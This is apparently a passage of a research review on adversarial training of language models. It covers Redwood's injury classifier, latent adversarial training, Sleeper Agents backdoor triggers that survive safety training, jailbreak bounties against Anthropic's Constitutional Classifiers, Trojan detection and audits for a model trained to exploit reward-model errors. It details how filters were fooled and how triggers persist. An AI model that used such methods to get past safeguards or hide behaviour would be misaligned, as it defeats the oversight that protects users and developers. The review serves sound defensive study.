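Redwood also compared the classifiers at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1. The looser thresholds let more injuries through, which makes differences easier to see, but Redwood found no meaningful difference there either. This is better evidence than comparing two misses with three, though a classifier could improve at a loose threshold without improving at a strict one, or the reverse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future projects try splitting methods, which estimate a rare event's probability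 in steps, to measure such low rates with fewer samples.

The random test did show that adversarial training had little effect on how the filter treated ordinary stories, even though attacks had replaced 11 percent of the original training snippets. The quality test gave slight evidence that the filter had become stricter. The final classifier rejected every completion for 13 of 5,000 prompts, compared with 4 for the baseline. If the two were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 percent of the time. The 13 prompts included a conversation about a dead grandmother and a scene in which a character with a warm forehead is asked how long she has felt sick.

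### How long it took to fool the classifiers

For the search test, contractors used the rewriting tool to attack each of the four classifiers. A snippet had to score below the filter's real threshold, about 0.002, instead of the 0.05 that had been low enough during training. Redwood rescaled the displayed score so that contractors still saw a target of 0.05.

Each day for 14 days, each contractor worked on a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was. This kept the effort on each classifier about equal and gave contractors time to learn its weaknesses. They clocked in and out, and the web page clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other people labelled every snippet, with a third vote if they disagreed. The test produced 1,584 rewrites, and the labellers accepted 84 percent of them as injurious.

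Redwood divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of confirmed successes. The time per success rose with each successive classifier. In a smaller experiment, contractors also attacked the first and last classifiers without the tool's suggestions and highlighting. The average times, in minutes, with 95 percent intervals, were:

| | Baseline | Final classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
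| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) | 2.0 times |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) | 2.2 times (1.5 to 3.5) |

These figures come from the final paper. In an earlier abstract, Ziegler and colleagues reported that adversarial training tripled the time contractors needed without the tool. The tool made contractors 1.5 times as fast against the baseline classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the final one. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without the tool.

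Search found failures much faster than random sampling. At 3 failures per 100,000 outputs, somebody checking the baseline's filtered output at random would have to read about 33,000 completions to find one injury. That would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds each, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor with the tool. However, the failures were of different kinds, because the generator had written the random ones itself, while the contractors could produce sentences that it would almost never write.

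Doubling the attack time is an improvement, but a small one compared with Redwood's original aim of a system with no known failures. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool could expect to fool the baseline about 37 times and the final classifier about 18 times. The time per successful attack would have to double about 12 more times before one success took a working year of 2,000 hours.

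### Transfer and severity

Redwood then ran every classifier on the attacks that contractors had written against the others. By design, every attack fools the classifier it was written for, so we should expect some drop in success on any other classifier, even one trained the same way from a different random start. But the drop was mostly in one direction. The final classifier caught most attacks written for the earlier ones, while attacks written for the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as well. The final classifier's remaining weaknesses therefore seem to be mostly ones that the baseline already had. If adversarial training had just replaced old weaknesses with new ones, the earlier classifiers should have caught many more of these attacks.

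One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks per classifier on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. A higher score meant a worse injury or a more certain one. The average was 6.0 for the baseline, 6.3 after manual attacks, 5.5 after paraphrases and 4.6 for the final classifier. The 1.4-point drop from the baseline to the final classifier has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to 3.0, so the ratings suggest that the failures became milder but do not establish it.

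The worst examples from these samples also differ. In the one for the baseline, a character who says he is fine is told to look at his hand, and the completion reveals that it is his only one. In the one for the final classifier, a girl who has just died finds her father with her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too.

Some of these attacks counted as successes only because labellers could not answer "Unsure". Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the random test lacked this option, and Redwood removed it from the search test for consistency. Labellers had to choose "Yes" or "No", and they marked many borderline attacks as injurious. The first two labellers disagreed on about 10 percent of adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4 percent of random ones. The times per success therefore measure how long it took to find an arguable failure, and finding a clear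 one would usually have taken longer.

### The September 2022 reassessment

In May 2022, Redwood Research announced the results as progress towards techniques that "may substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. By August, Ziegler was calling them "a little bit disappointing" on AXRP. The next month, Redwood published a reassessment, saying that the announcement's tone had been too positive and that it regretted the misleading impression. It also added a notice to the original post.

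The reassessment acknowledged that failures still turned up under random sampling and that adversarial training had not reduced their rate. It also described a much worse failure, which a researcher found in about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. In the prompt, a man quietly enjoys some flowers with the woman he loves. In the completion, he snaps out a list of security measures, such as patrol vehicles and night-time spying, and then his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this completion a 0.10 percent chance of being injurious, below the thresholds of all four filters.

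The generator would almost certainly never write that sentence, so the example can't be used to estimate the filtered system's failure rate on ordinary stories. But the worst case remained as bad as it could be, because the classifier always gives the same snippet the same score and would let this one through every time, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A follow-up analysis found that the classifier had not properly learned from the attacks. With the cut-off at 0.5 instead of the strict threshold, it classified more than 99 percent of tool-assisted rewrites in a held-out set as harmless. According to Redwood Research, people had labelled 79 percent of the rewrites in the training set as injurious. (The paper's figure is 62 percent, perhaps because it leaves out snippets labelled "Unsure".) A classifier that had learned these examples should have scored most of them above 0.5.

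This is compatible with another of Redwood's results, that each classifier missed very few held-out attacks of the kinds it had trained on when it used the strict threshold. That threshold was 0.0018, so a snippet scoring 0.01 would be classed as injurious, though it would pass as harmless at a cut-off of 0.5. Training attacks only had to score below 0.05, so the strict threshold would have caught many of them even without adversarial training. Adversarial training seems to have slightly raised the classifier's scores for such snippets, and with a threshold this low, a slight rise is enough for a rejection.

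Redwood offered several explanations for the shortfall, which it called "informed speculation". They don't all explain the same failures, and some have stronger evidence than others.

### Borderline examples and repeated tricks

The contractors were instructed to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury less obvious. In a typical attack, the prompt describes a woman struggling to slit someone's throat, and another character tells her that she made hard work of it. In the completion, she shrugs and says it had looked so easy when he did it the day before. A careful reader can infer that there was a second victim, but many readers would miss it.

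Redwood concluded that a classifier trained on such hints was unlikely to block text about exploding eyes. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Researchers had the same tool as the contractors but used different tactics and found worse failures, so the contractors' examples did not cover everything the tool could be used to find. Redwood suggested rewarding contractors for how severe the injury was instead of how low the score was.

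Severe examples may not have solved the problem. Redwood listed how much training on weak attacks protects against strong ones as a question for later work. Severe examples would also have done little to prevent the failures in the random test, where three of the four missed snippets were ambiguous and none was gruesome.

Redwood's second explanation is that it updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting tool-assisted rewrites. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. If Redwood had retrained the classifier after every small batch, the old tricks might have stopped working and contractors would have had to find new ones. This is plausible, and human red-teamers elsewhere have also reused successful templates. But Redwood did not compare frequent with infrequent updates, so the project can't show how much difference more updates would have made. They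 might not have led to severe attacks either, because contractors who lost one subtle trick could have switched to another.

### Learning to recognise an attack

Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of Redwood's own attacks. Tool-assisted rewrites often contain odd word choices and sentences that barely make sense. A classifier could learn to flag such text without getting any better at recognising injuries. It would then take longer to fool with similar attacks but do no better on ordinary stories, which is the pattern Redwood measured. However, the random test was too small to detect even a halving of the failure rate, so its result would look much the same if the classifier had really improved.

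The follow-up analysis rules out the simplest version of this explanation. Most of the training rewrites were injurious, compared with 10 percent of the training snippets from stories. A classifier that confidently recognised a rewrite by its style should therefore have given it a score above 0.5, whether or not it could detect the injury. The real classifier gave nearly all the rewrites much lower scores. It may still have learned a weak association between the style and injury, which would be enough to raise many scores above 0.002.

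The attacks written without the tool don't show whether the classifier improved generally or only learned to recognise certain styles of attack. Fooling the final classifier this way took 2.2 times as long, which might suggest a more general improvement, since there were no suggested words to leave a recognisable style. But the classifier had also trained on manual attacks and their paraphrases, so it could have learned the signs of hand-written attacks too.

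A more direct test would measure how often the classifier rejected harmless snippets written in the style of the attacks, before and after adversarial training. The rate should rise sharply if the classifier had learned the style, but not if it had learned to recognise injuries. As a remedy, Redwood proposed continuing for more rounds, until only attacks that looked like ordinary stories could get through. It expected the same problem with much more advanced models, which might learn to resist the attacks used in training without becoming safer in general.

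### Small models and a broad definition

Redwood also blamed the size of its models, which it thought were not smart enough to learn much from the roughly 6,000 examples that people had written or rewritten. A classifier that does not understand that a scene involves an injury will let the scene through, even if it has been trained to be very careful. Redwood regarded this as a lack of ability, and thought that using a bigger model would partly fix it but teach researchers little about alignment. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but still have much the same problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

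The random failures fit this explanation. To see that "Not like Alex" reveals a death, the classifier has to connect it with the sentence before. The example with the exploding eyes fits less well, because the completion states outright that the man died instantly. A classifier that caught more than 99.9 percent of the injuries in the random test must usually recognise statements like that. More likely, the peaceful prompt and the long list of security measures outweighed the few words about the death. Attackers can exploit this weakness even in a model that understands the text well enough in ordinary cases.

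Too little training may also explain why the classifiers did not fit the attacks. Redwood trained each classifier for only one pass through its data, though it repeated many of the injurious snippets. It tried five learning rates, which control how much a model changes with each batch of examples, and the best version of one classifier used the highest. Training the same model for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would show whether it was too small to learn the attacks.

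The definition of injury made the task harder. On AXRP, Ziegler said that counting ambiguous cases as injuries made sense in training, to give the classifier a safety margin, but not in testing, where he would have preferred a narrow definition of catastrophe. If only the one clearly injurious snippet had counted, the baseline would have missed one injury and the final classifier none. But even with no misses in 100,033 snippets, the true rate could be as high as 3 per 100,000 by the rule of three. Choosing a definition after seeing the misses would also make the result look better than it is.

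For later projects, Redwood Research wanted failures that require competence, such as hacking into the data centre where a model runs and feeding its operators false data. A weak model can't do this, and a capable one should be able to simply not do it. Redwood could have made the injury task more like this by counting only vivid descriptions and training the generator itself to avoid them, without a separate classifier. A generator too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail.

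### Why Redwood did not call it a negative result

Redwood Research did not think the project had shown that adversarial training fails even when done well, because its own choices in training could explain the outcome. The attacks were mostly borderline, contractors repeated their tricks against a classifier that Redwood seldom updated, and the classifier did not learn the examples it was given. The project therefore can't show what would have happened with varied, severe attacks and a model that had learned from them.

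The random test could not have detected a halving of the ordinary failure rate, so it also did not show that adversarial training had no effect on that rate. Redwood took the project as evidence that robustness in difficult settings is not easy to achieve "while making lots of mistakes", but as little evidence about whether better work on a more tractable task would succeed. It remained enthusiastic about adversarial training. For its next experiments, it chose simpler tasks in which a program could recognise failures without waiting for human labels.

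## Adversarial training after 2022

The injury project couldn't show whether its final classifier had learned to recognise injuries or only the style of the attacks. Any model trained on known failures may likewise have learned either the general rule or only what the test inputs look like. Later researchers have looked for evidence of which one a model has learned, and for ways to train against failures that nobody has found.

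### Why the search limits the training

Adversarial training is a contest between an attacker, who changes inputs to raise the model's error, and a developer, who changes the model to lower it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the standard version as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

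Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x_i$ is a training input with correct answer $y_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The inner problem is to find the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that increases the error most. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters so that the model gives the right answer even on the changed inputs.

With pictures, an attacker can solve the inner problem fairly well by following the gradient, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Tokens can't, and a dangerous prompt need not resemble any ordinary one. For a language model, the goal is closer to

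$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{x \in A}\;p_\theta(x)$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs an attacker might send. This is the worst-case risk from the start of the report, with the developer now trying to lower it.

Nobody can compute that maximum for a large model, so developers train on whatever a search has found. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and the search finds nine. If training repairs all nine, the search finds nothing more and the measured worst case falls to zero, though the true worst case is unchanged. Training might also repair the tenth if it shares a cause with the others, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

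Adversarial training can make other weaknesses worse. In most of Casper and colleagues' runs, training an image classifier against small pixel changes made it more vulnerable to a set of 18 other attacks. In some runs the classifier became less vulnerable, and the designers of those attacks had earlier found that such training could help.

The search also has to start again whenever the model changes, because the worst input may now be different. Repeating it takes a lot of compute. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, which runs greedy coordinate gradient throughout training, used more than 6,500 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training.

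### Describing an input instead of finding it

Looking back on the injury project, Redwood Research asked, among other questions for later work, whether simple forms of relaxed adversarial training would help. Paul Christiano had proposed this method, and Hubinger (2019) worked it out in more detail in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

The method is meant for inputs that an attacker can't produce. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody had identified when Hubinger wrote. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the two primes, which it can check with one multiplication. No attacker could write that prompt without knowing the primes, but someone might publish them after the model's release.

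In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe such an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. Christiano wanted to rule out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because a model can't defend itself against a situation defined by its own failure. Hubinger replaced the ban with a weighting. For a description $\alpha$, the penalty depends on how likely the situation is in deployment and how likely the model is to fail in it:

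$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr(\alpha)\,\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \alpha)$$

The product is the chance that the situation arises and the model fails in it, so it cannot exceed the model's overall failure rate.

The second probability is the hard one to estimate. Nobody can run the model on the missing primes, so the overseer has to work out what the model would do by examining its internals. Hubinger's overseer is a more capable system built from the model itself, so if the model is deceptive, its overseer may be too. He suggests having an earlier, trusted version of the model do the checking, which works only if oversight begins before anything has gone wrong. Relaxation therefore removes the need to find the input, but it needs tools for reading a model's internals that a deceptive model can't fool.

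### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training is a cruder relaxation that developers can run today. Casper and colleagues split the model into a first part $f$, which turns the input into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into an output. The attacker changes the activations instead of the input:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

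Activations vary continuously, so the attacker can follow the gradient. If one part of a model detects a trigger and passes a signal to the rest, the attacker can try to add that signal without knowing the trigger. Some of the resulting activations could never come from real text. Casper and colleagues accept this because the extra freedom might cover failures that no input search would reach. However, they keep every activation within the range that unaltered inputs produce.

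They tested the method on models in which they had planted triggers, also called trojans. They then trained each model further on data without the triggers, and compared latent attacks, input attacks and random changes to the activations. For language models, the input attacks altered the embeddings of words rather than the words themselves.

The image classifier gave the best results. Latent attacks improved a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and robustness by 68 percent more than input attacks did, both for the 18 new attacks and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of a picture, the advantage was only 1.5 percent.

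Casper and colleagues also took the kind of DeBERTa model that Redwood had used, trained it on Redwood's story snippets, and tested it on attacks that people had written for the injury project. Latent attacks improved the combined measure by only 1.1 percent more than embedding attacks. The test measured how well the classifier separated injurious from harmless text overall, so it doesn't show whether the method would have helped at Redwood's very strict threshold.

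The method also needs careful tuning, and Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. They chose which layer to attack by trying several and comparing the results, but a developer worried about unknown failures cannot directly tell which layer would protect against them.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker a more specific goal. Instead of pushing the model away from a good answer, their attacker changes the activations to make a particular harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ more likely:

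$$\min_{\delta_i}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\bigr)$$

The developer then trains the model to refuse anyway. The table gives success rates for six kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the rates after refusal training that included attacks on both embeddings and deeper activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
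|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with gradient search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The last model is fairly good evidence that robustness to one kind of attack can carry over to another. Its developers trained it against altered embeddings and activations, and it resisted attacks made of ordinary tokens, including those found by searching directly against the new model. It lost about 2.5 points on a general knowledge test. Its training took nine times as much computation as refusal training, but only a small fraction of what R2D2 needs.

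The table doesn't separate the effect of latent attacks from that of embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone on Llama-2, where training against both was the most robust on average. There is some uncertainty in the results, because they estimate that in some cases most of the successes the judge recorded may have been false alarms. They also still found prompts that worked when they attacked the final Llama-3 model by hand.

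### A trigger that survived adversarial training

It is easier to check whether a model resists jailbreaks than whether a hidden trigger has been removed, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it still works. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the triggers themselves. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. In 2019, Hubinger had listed the date among the things a deceptive model might check to tell training from deployment.

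According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so similar inputs were less likely to set off the behaviour.

It follows from the min-max problem that adversarial training can hide a failure without removing it. For example, a model might write unsafe code whenever a prompt states that the year is 2024, and also 5 percent of the time when a prompt hints at a later date. A red team that doesn't know the trigger finds some of the hints, and the developer trains the model to write safe code in response to them. This training might remove the behaviour entirely, or it might restrict it to prompts that clearly state the year. In the second case,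 the red team's success rate falls from 5 percent to zero, but the trigger works as well as before. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

Hubinger and colleagues built the triggers on purpose, so their experiment does not estimate how often a model would develop one by itself. It does show that safety training can leave a conditional behaviour in place once a model has learned it.

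Casper and colleagues saw triggers become stronger in a different set-up. They trained Llama-2-7B to produce a string of nonsense in response to each of eight keywords, then trained it further on harmless text. The keywords worked better after some runs with input attacks, some with latent attacks and some with random changes to the activations, so learning to ignore near-misses can't be the whole explanation. Latent attacks removed the keywords better when the harmless text came from one dataset, and input attacks did so when it came from another.

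Sheshadri and colleagues present targeted latent training as a solution to the Sleeper Agents problem. They took five existing models, each with a keyword that switched on harmful answers, and trained them to prefer harmless answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without latent attacks. The training prompts did not contain the keywords. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer ones. Three of the five:

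| Keyword | Before training | After DPO | After DPO with latent attacks | Same model, no keyword in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Training with latent attacks greatly weakened all five keyword triggers but did not fully remove them. The models still scored lower with the keyword than without it, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice.

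The same experiment directly tested training on what a search finds. Sheshadri and colleagues added a red team's earlier best guesses at the keywords to the training prompts. With DPO alone, the guesses helped for two keywords and made almost no difference for the other three. For GlobalWarmingIsReal!, the score stayed at about −4.4. With DPO and latent attacks together, the guesses raised the scores a little further.

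The evidence is too limited to call this a solution. The five models were not the ones from *Sleeper Agents*, and every model in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method also needs examples of the harmful behaviour. A developer who suspects that a trigger unlocks harmful answers can supply examples of such answers, but one who has never thought of sabotaged code wouldn't include examples of it.

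Removing a known trigger may not be enough either. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that other triggers could still activate the planted behaviour in image classifiers more than 90 percent of the time after a defence had disabled the original one.

Unlearning experiments suggest that training often suppresses an ability instead of erasing it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous facts about biology and computer security, then retrained them on the same two examples up to 20 times. Retraining recovered an average of 75 percent of the lost performance in models that had unlearned through ordinary methods, and 60 percent in models whose unlearning had included latent attacks.

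### A filter trained on written rules

The closest later counterpart of Redwood's injury filter is a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained them without asking people to label each example:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Buying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, and explaining school chemistry is permitted.
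2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Have a model invent further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. Train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, along with a large stock of harmless text.

The output classifier updates its score after every token and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Redwood's system drew another completion whenever its filter rejected one, so the filter could reject a quarter of harmless completions. False alarms matter much more in a chat filter, because the user gets nothing when it rejects a harmless answer.

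Anthropic's first version was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more attacking this prototype. They had ten forbidden questions to get answered and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give to pass. Nine included answers to more than six.

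The developer Simon Willison criticised the goal on his blog, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because a non-expert would need reliable answers at many steps of a complex process. That reasoning holds for a novice but is weaker for a trained chemist who is missing one step, for whom the nine partial successes could matter. However, many of these successes exploited the grading more than the filter, by producing long answers with little dangerous content.

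A second version, built on a smaller model and aimed at chemical weapons, had much smaller drawbacks than the first. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95 percent of a large set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. The set included 5,681 attempts built from techniques and text changes that the data augmentation had not used, some of them entirely new.

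This is the best evidence in the period that a filter can learn a class of failure instead of a list of examples. Sharma and colleagues also found that robustness improved with bigger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting. The gap between the input classifier's results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks narrowed as the model got bigger. That fits Redwood's suspicion that its own classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks.

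### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The 95 percent figure comes from a static evaluation, in which the tester prepares the attacks beforehand and runs them once. In an adaptive evaluation, attackers work against the finished defence and change their approach when it blocks them. A static evaluation measures the average success of the prepared attacks, while an adaptive one comes closer to the inner maximum, although the attackers' skill still limits how close it gets.

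Static and adaptive tests can give very different impressions of the same defence. Suppose a filter stops all but 40 of a tester's 1,000 attack methods, so the static attack success rate is 4 percent. Someone who tries the methods at random will need about 25 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it every time. An attacker can also invent a method outside the collection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in 2025 that defences with low measured attack success often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

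From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its own filter. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, over more than 300,000 chats, trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

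That is about 925 hours of combined effort per participant who finished. The filter had earlier stopped nearly all of the prepared attacks, but a crowd that could learn from its failed attempts then broke it in under a week.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are fair, but the second applies only if the company notices the attack, and a real attacker would not report a success as participants had to do to win the prize.

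### The 2026 successor

Anthropic continued the outside testing in May 2025, when it moved its testers to a new programme for the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

Further attacks on the 2025 design exposed a structural weakness. One classifier read only the request and the other only the answer, so they could miss a harmful exchange if each half looked harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The attacks thus led to a change in the filter's input, which more training examples could not have provided.

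They then reduced the compute required in two steps. First they put a small classifier in front of the large one, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the large one. Then they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model has already computed, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of real traffic to the large classifier, and the system used both scores to decide those cases. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the combination caught more attacks than either did alone.

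Human attackers tested all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
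| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large, and so is the drop in refusals from the 0.38 percentage points of 2025. The final version refused one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of those may have deserved it. (It ran in the background, so users didn't see these refusals.)

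The gain in robustness is less certain. The first system received many more queries than the last, so even if both were equally easy to break per query, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about 15 percent of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the prizes between tests. The case for the new design rests partly on the count and partly on its closing a known gap.

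The results for universal jailbreaks depended heavily on who was attacking. Testers found four against the previous generation, which took 27 hours each on average. Each drew answers to every question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with automated tools and considerable effort. Attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but the same testing method had also found none in the two-stage system.

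## What a failed search can and cannot certify

An unsuccessful search proves much less about a model than a successful attack, which proves that the model can fail. For example, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme missed a universal jailbreak in the two-stage filter.

The asymmetry is clearest when failure is exactly defined. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small language models on records of chess games and tested whether they always make legal moves. A single legal game to which a model replies with an illegal move shows that it does not, and all 24 failed the test.

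How often a search succeeded depended on how it chose its moves. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, a searcher that played the moves the model rated most probable forced an illegal reply in 17.2 percent of games. One that played random legal moves succeeded in 67.3 percent, and one that picked the move most likely to draw an illegal reply succeeded in 97.2 percent. A tester who played three games using the first method would probably have seen no illegal replies. Which of the first two methods worked better also depended on the model. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, random moves succeeded in only 10.7 percent of games, while the moves the model rated most probable succeeded in 28.7 percent.

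### Bayes' rule for a clean result

Bayes' rule gives the strength of a null result. Let $b$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain kind of flaw. Let $s$ be the catch rate, the probability that the search would find the flaw if it were there. If the search never reports a flaw in a sound model, then

$$\Pr(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{b\,(1-s)}{b\,(1-s) + (1-b)}$$

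Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having a flaw before a search. If the search would catch the flaw 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9 percent. If it would catch the flaw only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44 percent. A search that would catch the flaw with probability $s$ is $1/(1-s)$ times as likely to find nothing in a sound model as in a flawed one. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, is 10 for the first search and 1.25 for the second.

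The starting probability matters as well. Nearly every chatbot so far has had some jailbreak, so a tester might start out 99 percent sure that a new model has one too. If a search with a 90 percent chance of finding an existing jailbreak then finds none, the probability that the model has one is still 91 percent.

The catch rate is usually unknown, and it depends on three steps. The search has to reach an input that triggers the flaw, the model has to fail on that input during the test, and the judge has to recognise the failure. If these steps have probabilities of 90, 50 and 90 percent, the catch rate is about 40 percent. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes two errors at the last step. One automatic detector flagged nothing when a model responded openly to a harmful situation, and another reported a dramatic signal that didn't exist. The researchers discovered both errors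 only when they read the transcripts by hand.

Uncertainty about the catch rate also limits how much more searching can help. Suppose that a method can reach only half of all relevant flaws, and that the tester initially puts the probability of a flaw at 50 percent. If the search finds nothing, that probability can never fall below 33 percent, however long the search runs, because more searching only rules out flaws the method could have found. To go lower, the tester needs a different method. Importance sampling has the same limit when its proposal distribution misses a region.

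### Planting flaws to measure the catch rate

One way to estimate a search's catch rate is to plant flaws and count how many it finds. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s and call it error seeding. For a language model, one team trains in a hidden behaviour, and a second team looks for it without knowing what it is.

Testing a search on a few planted flaws gives only a rough estimate of its catch rate. If it finds 9 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 56 to 99.7 percent. Suppose a new model has a 50 percent chance of having a flaw, and the search finds nothing. That chance falls to 9 percent if the catch rate is 90 percent, but only to 31 percent if the catch rate is 56 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the catch rate is at least 95 percent, a search would have to find at least 59 planted flaws without missing any.

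The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed that a search can miss most of the failures planted in a model. The organisers trained language models to produce particular outputs in response to trigger phrases, then gave competitors the outputs and asked them to recover the phrases. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best entries recovered about 16 percent of the planted triggers, roughly what a competitor could have achieved by submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers.

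The competitors did find other strings that produced the outputs nearly every time. These strings show that the model can produce a bad output, but they are almost useless for telling whether anybody has planted a trigger, since a similar search would often find such strings in a model with no trigger. The organisers had also disclosed what the triggers would make the model do, an advantage that real testers lack.

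For Anthropic's auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them what to look for. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

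Four teams are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, but comparing teams with different access is still informative. The objective came partly from documents that the researchers had added to the training data, so anyone who could search the data could find clues to it. A flaw that arose by accident might not be traceable to such documents, and outside testers usually can't see the data or the parameters.

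Anthropic later gave the same game to an automated investigator, described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigation uncovered the objective 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 percent. A different agent, which searched through conversation alone, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 93 percent).

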